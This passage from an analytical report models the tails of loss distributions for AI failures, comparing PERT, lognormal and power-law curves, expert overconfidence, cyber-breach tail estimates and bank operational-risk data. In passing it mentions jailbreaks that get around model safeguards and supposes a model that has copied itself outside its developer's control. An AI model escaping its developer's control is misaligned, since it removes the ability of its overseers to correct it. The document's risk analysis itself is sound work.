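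P(loss > x) = (1 − x / b)^5

Setting this to 5 percent gives x = 0.451 × b, so the maximum, b, is about 2.2 times the 95 percent quantile. For any other PERT for a quantity that cannot be negative, the maximum is a smaller multiple of that quantile. The table compares this curve with the example. All the curves give a 5 percent chance of a loss above $100 million.

| Quantile | PERT | Lognormal | Lognormal with a power-law tail, α = 1 |
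|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $29 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 95 percent | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99 percent | $134 million | $260 million | $500 million |
| 99.9 percent | $166 million | $756 million | $5 billion |
| Maximum | $222 million | none | none |

The 99.9th percentile loss is 4.6 times as high under the lognormal as under the PERT, and 30 times as high under the power law. The PERT assigns zero probability to a loss above $222 million, whereas the lognormal assigns it about 1 in 75.

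The PERT also fits poorly at the bottom of the range. Its 95 percent quantile can be at most about 44 times its 5 percent quantile, so no PERT fits an interval from $1 million to $100 million. The PERT in the table has a 5 percent quantile of $2.3 million and a median almost three times the lognormal's, so its mean is $37 million, compared with $27 million for the lognormal. An analyst who compared only the means would think the PERT was the more cautious curve.

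SaferAI chose bounded curves because they are flexible and rule out impossible values. These are good reasons for bounding a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but poor ones for bounding damage, because the fitting procedure sets the maximum without regard to how much an attacker could destroy.

### How often 90 percent intervals contain the truth

Even if an expert understands the question and gives a range for a single loss, the range may be too narrow. Coverage is the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value, and for 90 percent intervals it should be 90 percent. Psychologists have measured coverage for decades by asking people for ranges on questions with known answers.

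McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90 percent intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. They asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, so their ranges must have been narrower to miss it about as often.

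Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004) measured how much too narrow people's ranges are. In some cases they were only 40 percent as wide as good calibration required. On a bell curve, shrinking a 90 percent interval to 40 percent of its width reduces its coverage to 49 percent, which is close to the usual finding. The same people were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers, so the error lies largely in how people turn what they know into a range. Soll, Palley and colleagues similarly conclude in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are aware that their knowledge is limited but do not know how to reflect this in the probabilities they state.

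Professional panels do not do much better. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) analysed an exercise for a Japanese programme on geological disposal, in which 21 experts gave 90 percent intervals for 16 questions with known answers. The best expert's intervals contained the truth 14 times and the second best's 12 times. If all 21 experts had a true coverage of 70 percent and their errors were independent, there would be a 98 percent chance of at least two scoring 13 or more. Only one did, so typical coverage on this panel was probably below 70 percent. This inference is weaker than the 98 percent figure suggests, because the experts answered the same questions and may have shared misconceptions.

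These studies cover facts with one true value. An interval for the next AI loss must account for both the expert's ignorance and the variation between failures, and none of these studies tests intervals of that kind. An expert who had seen many incidents might know the variation well, but few experts have seen many AI failures, so there is little reason to expect their intervals to be right more often than usual.

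### Quizzes, discussion and the IDEA protocol

Advocates of expert estimates recommend training to correct overconfidence. Trainees give ranges for quiz questions, check them against the answers, and widen their ranges until about nine in ten contain the correct answer.

A short quiz is a weak test of whether the training has worked. If a trainee must get at least nine of ten questions right, someone with a true coverage of 90 percent passes 74 percent of the time, someone with 70 percent passes 15 percent of the time, and someone with 50 percent passes about 1 percent of the time. The quiz therefore identifies the worst cases, but a trainee with 70 percent coverage who takes five such quizzes without improving has a 55 percent chance of passing at least one. Dharmarathne and colleagues find that a reliable test needs far more questions than the 10 to 30 that an expert exercise can realistically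 include. Their own test did not certify even the expert who got 14 out of 16 right.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI followed, relies on discussion instead. Experts first answer alone, then see one another's answers and reasons, then answer again, and the organisers average the final answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested it on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would record on one reef. After 58 people had completed both rounds, the organisers converted all the intervals to 80 percent intervals and compared the forecasts with 13 later measurements.

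Median coverage across the eight groups rose from 69 percent before the discussion to 77 percent after it, close to the target of 80. That is one more correct interval out of 13. The intervals were on average no wider afterwards, so the groups improved mainly by moving them. The study had no control group that revised its answers without a discussion, so the improvement may come partly from thinking twice. Pooling the answers of all 58 people gave 69 percent in both rounds, so adding people did not improve coverage. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy. One participant who had given 90 percent intervals got only 5 of 13 right.

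It is a useful result, but reef scientists have years of measurements to consult. Nobody has a comparable series for AI losses.

The study also notes that the four questions do not define whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, and do not ask how the remaining probability divides between the two sides of the range. The protocol's designers did not intend the questions alone to produce a probability curve, so an analyst who treats the answers as a 5 percent quantile, a most likely value and a 95 percent quantile has added assumptions.

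An analyst who wants 90 percent intervals must also stretch the ranges of experts who stated a lower confidence, and the method of stretching affects the tail. Suppose an expert's best guess is $10 million, the highest plausible loss is $60 million, and the confidence is 70 percent. The reef study stretched ranges linearly, multiplying the distance from the best guess by the ratio of the two confidence levels. Here that gives an upper bound of 10 + 50 × 90/70, or $74 million. If the loss is lognormal with a median of $10 million, the right upper bound is $172 million. The reef study used the linear ranges to show participants one another's answers, average each group's answers and score coverage. It reports that fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the discussion. For a loss curve, however, the linear upper bound in this example would be less than half the lognormal one.

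### The ranges in the SaferAI study

Murray and colleagues could not measure coverage, because nobody knows the true values of factors for attacks with hypothetical AI systems. Instead, they tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, since an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has reason to be less sure of it. For each expert, they calculated a rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group average. A value of 1 means that the expert's ranges always widened as the guesses moved further from the average, and 0 means no relation.

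The values ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly at all. This is indirect evidence, since the whole group could be far from the truth. But it gives an analyst a reason not to treat all nine sets of ranges as equally good. The simulation treats them as equally good by picking an expert at random.

The language model gave narrower ranges than the human experts, especially at high levels of AI ability, and its five simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the people did. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. In places, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was more than ten times the model's. The instructions in *A Methodology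 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident", but this evidently does not correct the model's overconfidence.

In two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to the AI of 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and often replaced a wide, skewed baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one. When the minimum and most likely values of a PERT distribution are close to zero, its mean is about one-sixth of the maximum, so halving the maximum roughly halves the mean. Eight of the nine models use the language model's ranges.

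Human reviewers may not catch such errors. To test its review process, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, gave the model to a cybersecurity expert, and warned that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. SaferAI had changed one of them from a range of 20 to 90 percent to a range of 60 to 95 percent. The expert suggested 40 to 80 percent, which has a more sensible centre than the falsified range but is much narrower than the original.

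### Widening the interval to match its coverage

Coverage can be turned into a correction. Keep the median at $10 million and the range at $1 million to $100 million, but suppose that only a share c of losses fall inside it. On the log scale each end is ln 10, or 2.303, from the centre, so

σ = 2.303 / z

where z is the number of standard deviations on either side of the centre that contain a share c of a bell curve. For 90 percent z is 1.645, which gives the familiar σ of 1.40. For 70 percent it is 1.036 and for 50 percent 0.674. The table shows the resulting quantiles, with the ratio to the uncorrected figure in brackets.

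| True coverage | σ | 99 percent quantile | 99.9 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.4 | $260 million | $756 million |
| 80 percent | 1.8 | $650 million (2.5) | $2.6 billion (3.4) |
| 70 percent | 2.2 | $1.8 billion (6.8) | $9.6 billion (13) |
| 60 percent | 2.7 | $5.8 billion (22) | $47 billion (62) |
| 50 percent | 3.4 | $28 billion (108) | $382 billion (505) |

The lower rows are hard to believe. With 50 percent coverage, the average failure would cost $3.4 billion, 340 times the median, and one serious failure in a hundred would cost more than $28 billion. Few experts would accept such a curve as a description of their beliefs. It is a mechanical correction that assumes that the median is right, that the misses fall evenly on both sides, and that the corrected losses are still lognormal.

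None of these assumptions is safe. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors of single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails. If so, experts' central guesses are sometimes wrong by far more than a bell curve would predict. Averaging across experts may not help, because averages of fat-tailed quantities do not always converge as the panel grows.

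Even at 70 percent coverage, which would be a good result for an untrained panel, the correction raises the 99.9 percent quantile 13-fold.

### Overconfidence and the choice of curve

A narrow interval often causes a larger error than the wrong curve. When the interval was correct but the tail followed a power law with an α of 1, the understatement factor was 1.9 at the 99 percent quantile and 6.6 at the 99.9 percent quantile. An interval with 70 percent coverage produces larger errors at both quantiles, even when losses are lognormal. The order has reversed by the 99.99 percent quantile, where the lognormal with 70 percent coverage gives $39 billion and the power law with a correct interval gives $50 billion.

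An analyst who sees several losses far above the expert's upper bound cannot easily tell whether the expert was overconfident or the tail is heavy, because a wide lognormal resembles a power law. With a σ of 2.2, the lognormal's local tail index at $100 million is 0.70, compared with 1.47 for the original curve.

Both errors can also occur together. If the range has 70 percent coverage and the misses fall evenly on both sides, 15 percent of losses exceed $100 million instead of 5 percent. If losses above $100 million follow a power law with tail exponent α, every quantile in that tail is 3^(1/α) times what the analyst calculated from the 5 percent figure.

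| Curve above $100 million | 99.9 percent quantile, 90 percent coverage | 70 percent coverage | 50 percent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $756 million | $9.6 billion | $382 billion |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Power law, α = 1 | $5 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Power law, α = 0.7 | $27 billion | $128 billion | $266 billion |

For a power law with an α of 1, allowing for overconfidence multiplies the estimate by three to five, compared with 13 to 505 for the lognormal. The lognormal's tail steepness is calculated from the width of the interval, so an error in the width has a larger effect farther into the tail. The power law's α comes from a separate source, so the expert's mistake changes only the estimated chance of reaching the tail. With a reliable α, the estimate therefore depends much less on whether the expert's interval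 was wide enough.

The table is calculated for overconfident experts whose intervals miss equally often in both directions. If an expert thinks mainly of familiar, cheap failures, most of the misses may be losses above the interval. If only 5 percent of losses fall below $1 million and 25 percent exceed $100 million, coverage is still 70 percent, but the power-law figures in the 50 percent column apply.

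## Whether AI losses follow a power law

The size of the lognormal's error depends mainly on α, and nobody has estimated α from losses that AI systems caused. Analysts have to use estimates from other kinds of loss, such as data breaches and industrial accidents. Data on those losses suggest heavy tails but are seldom enough to tell whether the distribution is a true power law, and there are reasons both for and against applying them to AI.

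### Records of AI failures

The longest series on AI failures gives their number but not their severity or cost. It comes from the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) analysed the monitor's records from January 2018 to October 2024. The monitor logged about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and 844 in its busiest month, in early 2024. These figures help in estimating how often failures occur, although some of the rise may come from growing press attention.

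Insurance claims would be more useful because each comes with a sum of money, but insurers do not yet have closed claims for AI agents. Xu and colleagues describe too few database deletions to determine a tail index, even if each came with an audited cost.

Cyber losses show how slowly such a record builds up. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used Advisen, a commercial database of 111,253 cyber incidents, and found a usable financial loss for only about one in twenty. On average, 182 days passed before anyone noticed an incident and another 836 days before it entered the database. The second delay is partly due to Advisen adding many old events between 2016 and 2018. With the same delays, a typical AI failure from 2026 would enter the record in 2029.

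Estimating α precisely takes many losses. When a power law holds above a threshold, the standard error of the estimated α is about α / √n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. The table applies this formula to the running example, in which 5 percent of serious failures cost more than $100 million, and assumes that the true α is 1.

| Losses above $100 million | Serious failures with a recorded cost | 95 percent range for α | Resulting 99.9 percent quantile |
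|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.4 to 1.6 | $1.1 billion to $3 trillion |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 | $2.6 billion to $13 billion |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | $4.0 billion to $6.5 billion |

Selective reporting adds an error that more data won't remove. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of a loss doubles its chance of reaching the database. The recorded losses then follow a power law whose α is lower than the true one by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so a true α of 1.3 appears as 1.0. If companies keep their worst losses quiet, the recorded α can instead be too high.

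Eling and colleagues looked for this bias in the Advisen data by comparing incidents in the six months before and after each US state began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. If companies had been hiding small breaches, typical recorded losses should have dropped after the law took effect. Most of the tests found no significant change. That is mildly reassuring about breaches of personal data in the US, but companies have no comparable duty to disclose the cost of most AI failures.

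With so little data, some AI researchers assume a heavy tail. Cebrian and colleagues simulate a regulator who receives more reports of AI risks than it can investigate. They draw the potential damage in each report from a Pareto distribution, with an α of 1.5 for reports from experts, 2 for crowdsourced reports and 3 for reports from ordinary users. They chose these values to resemble earlier studies qualitatively, which is enough for comparing ways to rank reports. But the choice of α greatly changes the probability of extreme damage. The chance of damage at least 100 times the minimum is 1 in 1,000 for an expert's report and 1 in a million for an ordinary user's.

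*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes starting from a "lookalike", a curve fitted to a similar process without AI, such as the time a conventional robot takes to pick goods in a warehouse. With a small probability ε, the model draws from a generalized Pareto distribution instead, to represent rare extreme failures. The model therefore includes a tail, but experts have to guess its weight ε and shape parameter ξ until there are enough AI data to re-estimate them.

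### Cyberattacks and data breaches

Data breaches are an obvious comparison for many AI failures, since both can spread through software and expose a great deal at once. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examines 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the US, measured by the number of people's records lost. Above about 70,000 records, the losses followed a power law with an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 over more than three orders of magnitude. The distribution had the same shape in businesses, schools, government and medical institutions, and it did not change as the number of breaches grew.

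They also tested whether the data needed a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential, which can approximate a power law but can also fall faster. It fitted significantly better below 70,000 records, but the extra flexibility made no difference above that point. They did not test the lognormal.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different conclusion using 2,253 US breaches from a database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit. They fitted more than 20 curves to the whole range of breach sizes and checked each with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative curve and the fitted one. The test rejected every curve except the lognormal. Even the lognormal fitted imperfectly above a million records, where there were few breaches.

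The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Edwards and colleagues rejected a power law for breaches of all sizes, while Maillart and Sornette proposed one only for the largest. Edwards and colleagues call the earlier power law indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal distribution.

We can check this with their forecasts, which give the chance of at least one malicious breach above various sizes over the next one and three years. These chances imply an expected number of breaches above each size. That number falls with a local tail index of about 0.8 between 1 million and 5 million records, and about 1.1 between 80 million and 130 million. The lognormal's index must rise with size, but it rises only slightly over these two orders of magnitude.

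A breach announced later is weak evidence for a power law. Edwards and colleagues put the chance of a malicious US breach of at least 130 million records between September 2015 and September 2018 at 16 percent. In 2017 Yahoo announced that a 2013 hack had affected all of its nearly 3 billion accounts. If their curve continues to bend at the same rate, a breach that large had a chance of roughly 1 in 250 over the three years. A power law with an α of 0.7 beyond 130 million records gives about 1 in 50. The breach was therefore about five times as likely under the power law, but it is a single case, and an obvious one to pick with hindsight because it set the record.

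If every record cost the same, α would be 0.7 for dollar losses as well as for records. Edwards and colleagues cite a formula in which the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76, so a breach ten times larger costs about 5.8 times as much. Under that formula, α for dollar losses is 0.7 / 0.76, or 0.92. The data behind the formula are not public.

Eling and colleagues estimated α directly from dollar losses. They ranked the losses above a threshold from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to log rank against log loss. α is the slope of that line without its minus sign. The table gives their results for Advisen and for SAS OpRisk, a database of publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, from which they extracted 2,123 cyber events.

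| Database and type of event | Unit | Losses above the threshold | α | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | dollars | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | dollars | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | dollars | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | dollars | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, malicious | records | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
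| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, negligent | records | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the average cyber loss is infinite in most cases. The evidence is strong for breached records, but three of the four ranges for dollar losses extend above 1, so a finite average remains possible. The estimates for malicious events, 0.90 and 0.97, are close to the 0.92 from the cost formula, which gives some support for a value near 1.

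A third study is closer to what people fear from AI, because it covers single events that harm many organisations. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini language model to find cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that had a common cause. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims, linked to over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors. Four of the ten largest events were known catastrophes with economic losses of around $1 billion or more, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024.

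The number of victims followed a power law with an α of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims was about 5.5 times rarer. Henderson and colleagues report the exponent of the density, 1.74, which is always one more than α. They measured size by victims because insurance payouts don't show the full loss, which may exceed the policy limit. Victim counts only roughly match dollar losses, since the event that ranked seventh by victims was one of the four catastrophes.

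They then extrapolated to an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, for which they assume a loss of about $200 billion. They estimated that such an event would occur once in 206 years on average. The standard deviation of this estimate across 10,000 resampled versions of the data was 621 years, about three times as large, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

### Other technological losses

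Chen and colleagues collected estimates of α from outside computing, including 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Cost overruns in information technology projects can have an α of 1 or less. A power law fitted to the largest US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of people affected, has an α of about 1.3, but it fits poorly.

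Chen and colleagues were studying losses with an infinite mean, so they looked for examples of them. Their list shows that an α below 1 occurs in many fields, but it is not a random sample of technological risks. They also point out that no one can be certain that an infinite-mean model generated a real dataset, because every dataset has a finite average.

### Telling a lognormal from a power law

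On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the chance of exceeding a given loss is a straight line for a power law and a curve that bends downward for a lognormal. A wide lognormal bends so gently that it looks straight over two or three orders of magnitude. In the breach data, for example, an index that rises from 0.8 to 1.1 stays within the range of 0.63 to 1.17 that Eling and colleagues report for malicious losses in Advisen, so we could not distinguish it from a constant 0.9 with their data.

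Researchers have chosen many different curves. *Distributions*, an online guide for security analysts, lists six studies of the size of cyber losses or breaches. Two chose a power law, and the others chose a gamma distribution, a lognormal, a lognormal with additional skew, and a lognormal combined with a generalized Pareto.

The standard formal method comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. It has four steps:

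1. Choose the size above which a power law fits best, and estimate α from the values above it.
2. Measure the largest gap between the data's cumulative curve and the fitted power law.
3. Generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law, refit each one, and find the share whose gap is larger than the real one. If this share, the p-value, is below 0.1, reject the power law.
4. If the power law survives, compare how probable it makes the data with how probable a lognormal makes them.

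Passing the third step means only that the data could have come from a power law. Henderson and colleagues applied the method and got a p-value of 0.52, well above 0.1. In the fourth step, the lognormal fitted slightly better, but chance could easily have produced the difference. They used the power law anyway because they wanted a worst case.

Shalizi (2010) said in the talk *So, You Think You Have a Power Law?* that many claimed power laws disappear under reliable tests or are at best "not proven". In remarks quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that the lognormal was competitive in almost all of the two dozen data sets he and two colleagues had examined, each of which somebody had called a power law. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) similarly warns that the true shape of the upper tail is often too obscure to distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

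Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette applied a test to city sizes that can also be applied to losses. An analyst can calculate how much data it needs to reach a given power, which is the chance that it rejects a wrong hypothesis. The test divides each loss by the threshold and takes the logarithm. If the losses follow a power law, these logarithms have an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If the losses are lognormal, the logarithms follow the upper end of a bell curve, and their standard deviation is smaller than their mean. The test rejects the power law when the standard deviation divided by the mean falls too far below 1.

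For lognormal losses above the 95 percent quantile, the ratio is 0.89 for any σ. In a sample of n losses from a power law, the ratio varies around 1 with a standard error of about 1/√n. With 100 losses, the standard error is 0.10, about as large as the 0.11 difference the test has to detect. The table gives the approximate chance that the test rejects a power law when the losses are lognormal, if it wrongly rejects a true power law 5 percent of the time.

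| Losses above the 95 percent quantile | All losses | Chance of rejecting the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 12 percent |
| 100 | 2,000 | 23 percent |
| 200 | 4,000 | 46 percent |
| 400 | 8,000 | 78 percent |

No other unbiased test with the same error rate has a better chance of detecting this alternative. The largest sample of cyber losses in dollars that Eling and colleagues used had 156 losses above its threshold. With that many, the test would have about a one in three chance of rejecting a power law if the alternative were true, so an analyst learns very little when it fails to reject one.

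The test is far more effective on the whole range. Above the median, a lognormal's ratio is 0.76, and a sample of 150 losses, about 75 of them above the median, is enough for an 80 percent chance of rejecting the power law. This explains how Edwards and colleagues could confidently reject a power law for all breaches while the shape of the tail remained in doubt.

For an analyst with an expert's interval, this uncertainty matters less than how steeply the curve falls over the losses relevant to the decision. With the cost formula above, the lognormal that Edwards and colleagues fitted to breaches has a local tail index of about 1.1 to 1.4 in dollars for breaches of 1 million to 130 million records. The lognormal from the expert's $1 million to $100 million interval has a local tail index of 1.5 at the top of the interval and 2.4 at the 99.9th percentile. If AI losses resembled breaches, the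 expert's curve would therefore have too thin a tail even if the lognormal were the right family.

### Reasons to expect a heavy tail

Many users of advanced AI rely on the same few models. If a fault in one model harms every customer who relies on it, the total loss is roughly the number of customers times the average loss. The total then has the same tail index as the number of customers, provided that losses per customer have a thinner tail. The events Henderson and colleagues studied work this way, since a single software supplier can expose thousands of organisations. Their α of 0.74 is the best available evidence on shared failures, although it describes conventional software.

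How much a single failure can reach may have a similar effect. Maillart and Sornette attribute their α of 0.7 to the sizes of organisations, which follow a power law with an index of about 1. The largest breaches grow as organisation size to the power of 1.3, so a breach of V records requires an organisation of size at least proportional to V^(1/1.3). The number of such organisations falls as V^(−0.77), and 0.77 is within the margin of error of 0.7.

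The explanation requires large breaches to be almost as easy as small ones once an attacker is inside. This seems plausible for AI agents too. An agent with permission to change a database can delete all of it as easily as one entry, so the size of the loss depends mostly on how much the agent controls. But the link between an organisation's size and its losses is uncertain even for breaches, as Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the enrolment of US universities and the size of their breaches.

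Failures may also cause further failures. Perrier expects errors in an AI component to spread through the workflow around it, and proposes ways to model this spread but does not measure it. In a simple cascade, each failure causes R further failures on average. When R is exactly 1, the chance that a cascade includes more than n failures falls as 1/√n, a power law with an α of 0.5. When R is below 1, the power law holds only up to a cutoff, beyond which the chance falls exponentially. The cutoff is around 5 failures when R is 0.5, 190 when R is 0.9 and 20,000 when R is 0.99. Cascades therefore give a heavy tail only in systems connected tightly enough for R to be close to 1, and nobody has measured R for AI systems.

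Software also copies errors quickly. Suppose that the damage from an error grows exponentially at a rate g until someone stops it, and that the chance of stopping it in any short period is constant, at a rate r. The final damage follows a power law with

α = r / g

If the damage doubles every hour and people have a 50% chance of stopping it each hour, α is 1. If the damage doubles every half hour and the chance of stopping it each hour is still 50%, α falls to 0.5. Faster AI systems would therefore produce heavier tails unless people, or other AI systems, also detect errors faster. This is the clearest reason to think that α could be lower for AI than for older technologies, but it assumes that the chance of stopping the error stays constant however large the damage becomes.

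### Reasons to expect a thinner tail

People usually notice a large failure sooner than a small one. In that case r rises as the damage grows, and the tail becomes thinner than a power law's. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, a destructive computer virus that spread around the world in 2017. As news of it travelled, companies it had not reached began switching off their computers. They also mention that many forecasts of Covid infections were too high because the models left out people's reactions to the danger.

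The concentration of users on a few models may help limit losses, since a provider can correct an error for everybody at once. Cebrian and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Online communities spread more than 1,400 of them between December 2022 and December 2023, but they became less common after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023. However, a central update can also cause a failure, as CrowdStrike's did. Nor would an update reach a model that had copied itself outside its developer's control.

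Every loss also has a limit. Maillart and Sornette found that the tail of breach sizes stops at a point that depends on the size of the organisation. A customer of an AI company can lose no more than it owns and owes, and the world's total wealth is finite. A limit affects the quantile an analyst needs only if it is low enough. In the running example, an α of 1 puts the 99.9 percent quantile at $5 billion. According to Henderson and colleagues, five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion, after adjusting for inflation. A limit as large as the world economy would therefore barely change that quantile, although it would greatly affect the mean. A limit on what one AI system can reach, such as a restriction on the accounts it can access, could be much lower.

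A further objection is that small and large failures may have different causes and so follow different curves. Edwards and colleagues tested whether large breaches came from a separate process and rejected the idea. Henderson and colleagues likewise assume that events below and above $1 billion follow the same curve, but they had only four events above $1 billion to check this against. The objection is stronger for AI, because a coding agent that deletes a customer's files has little in common with an AI system that disables a power grid, and many examples of the first could not be used to estimate how often to expect the second. This casts doubt on any extrapolation, including a lognormal one, and the true tail could be either heavier or thinner than the extrapolated one.

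### A range for α

For AI failures above $100 million, a defensible range for α is 0.7 to 1.5, with 1 as a central value. The range reflects a judgement about which records are relevant and has no confidence level.

The central value for α rests mainly on estimates of 0.90 and 0.97 for dollar losses from malicious cyber events. The lower end reflects estimates of 0.74 for events with many victims and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. Values as low as 0.43 come from counts of breached records, which grow faster than costs do. The upper end allows for the estimate of 1.3 for blackouts, the upper estimates for earthquakes, and the chance that people will stop the largest AI failures early. The most comparable loss records do not support an α of 2 or 3, which Cebrian and colleagues assume for reports from the public.

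In the running example, this range of α makes the lognormal's 99.9 percent quantile too low by a factor of 1.8 to 35, with 6.6 at the central value. The upper half of the α range suits failures that stay within one customer and that people can quickly reverse. The lower half suits a fault in a model that thousands of organisations use at once.

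## What banks found when they fitted lognormal and Pareto distributions

In the 2000s, regulators and researchers compared how well lognormal and power-law distributions fit banks' records of operational losses. This is the best-documented precedent for AI losses, because banks faced the same difficulty. Most failures caused small losses, a few caused enormous ones, and hardly any bank had suffered enough enormous losses to know how often they happen. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) mentions $6 billion that Société Générale lost to fraudulent trading and $225 million that Bank of America lost through systems integration failures.

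Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, nevertheless required a bank that modelled its own operational risk to hold enough to cover a year's total losses in 999 years out of 1,000. This amount is the 99.9 percent quantile of annual loss. In some countries a bank could skip the modelling and hold 15 percent of its gross income instead. The Basel Committee, the group of regulators that wrote the agreement, has since withdrawn the modelling option.

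### The loss distribution approach

The usual way to estimate this quantile was the loss distribution approach, which has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution for the number of losses in a year. Nearly every bank used the Poisson, with its own average yearly count as the mean.
2. Choose a distribution for the size of a single loss, and fit it to the losses on record.
3. Draw a number of losses for one simulated year, draw a size for each, and add them up. After a million such years, the capital estimate is the total that only 1,000 of them exceed.

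Hubbard and Seiersen's recipe works the same way, except that an expert's interval replaces the records in step 2.

Step 2 matters so much because the quantile of a year's total depends on single losses far rarer than one in a thousand. According to *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007), a bank with $100 billion in assets might have 500 losses above $10,000 in a year. A thousand years would bring 500,000 losses, so the capital estimate depends on roughly the worst loss in 500,000. If the losses follow a power law with an α of 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is $10,000 / x, which falls to 1 in 500,000 at $5 billion. That is 5 percent of the bank's assets, about as much capital as regulators required for all of its risks.

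### Losses pooled from 89 banks

In 2002 the Basel Committee collected data on 47,269 operational losses above €10,000 that 89 banks in 19 countries had suffered in 2001. *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli's 2004 working paper for the Bank of Italy, sorted these losses into Basel's eight business lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and pooled the banks within each line. It then compared the distributions conventionally used in insurance with an extreme value model, which fits a generalized Pareto distribution only to the losses above a high threshold. The extreme value model described the largest losses better in all eight lines.

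*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports eight estimates of α, ranging from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite average loss, but only two of those were below 1 by a statistically significant margin. The six included corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. Cirillo and Taleb object that a bank cannot lose more than its value, so the true tail must end somewhere, even if that point is too remote to show up in the data.

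Despite the infinite averages, Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, describe Moscadelli's capital figures as reasonable and note that they supported Basel's simple rule of 15 percent of gross income. But Moscadelli pooled the losses of 89 banks, whereas under Basel II each bank was to estimate its own tail from its own records.

### Six banks, one at a time

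De Fontnouvelle and colleagues separately analysed six large international banks from the same survey. For each bank, they fitted nine curves to all its losses, and then to its losses from each event type (such as external fraud) and each business line. They assessed each curve's fit with a chi-square test, which compares the number of losses in each size range with the number the curve predicts.

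The lognormal did well, passing at the 5 percent level in 27 of the 40 breakdowns by event type or business line, compared with 31 for the generalized Pareto. On this evidence, a bank's analyst would have had little reason to prefer either.

Both fitted curves implied implausible average losses at some banks. The generalized Pareto fitted to all of a bank's losses gave an α between 0.78 and 1.15, close to Moscadelli's range, and implied an infinite average loss at two banks. The lognormal implied an average loss of less than one dollar at three of the six banks, although the survey covered only losses above €10,000. A few very large losses had raised σ and lowered the median so much that every recorded loss lay deep in the curve's upper tail.

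They then looked only at the largest losses, using the Hill estimator, the standard estimator of the shape parameter ξ. It averages the logarithms of the losses above a threshold and subtracts the logarithm of the threshold. In small samples it makes the tail look too heavy, and the bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of losses used. They therefore calculated the estimate for many numbers of losses, fitted a straight line to the results, and took its value at zero. The corrected ξ ranged from 0.50 to 0.86, so α ranged from 1.16 to 2.0, and the average loss was finite at every bank. Pooling the six banks gave an α of 1.47.

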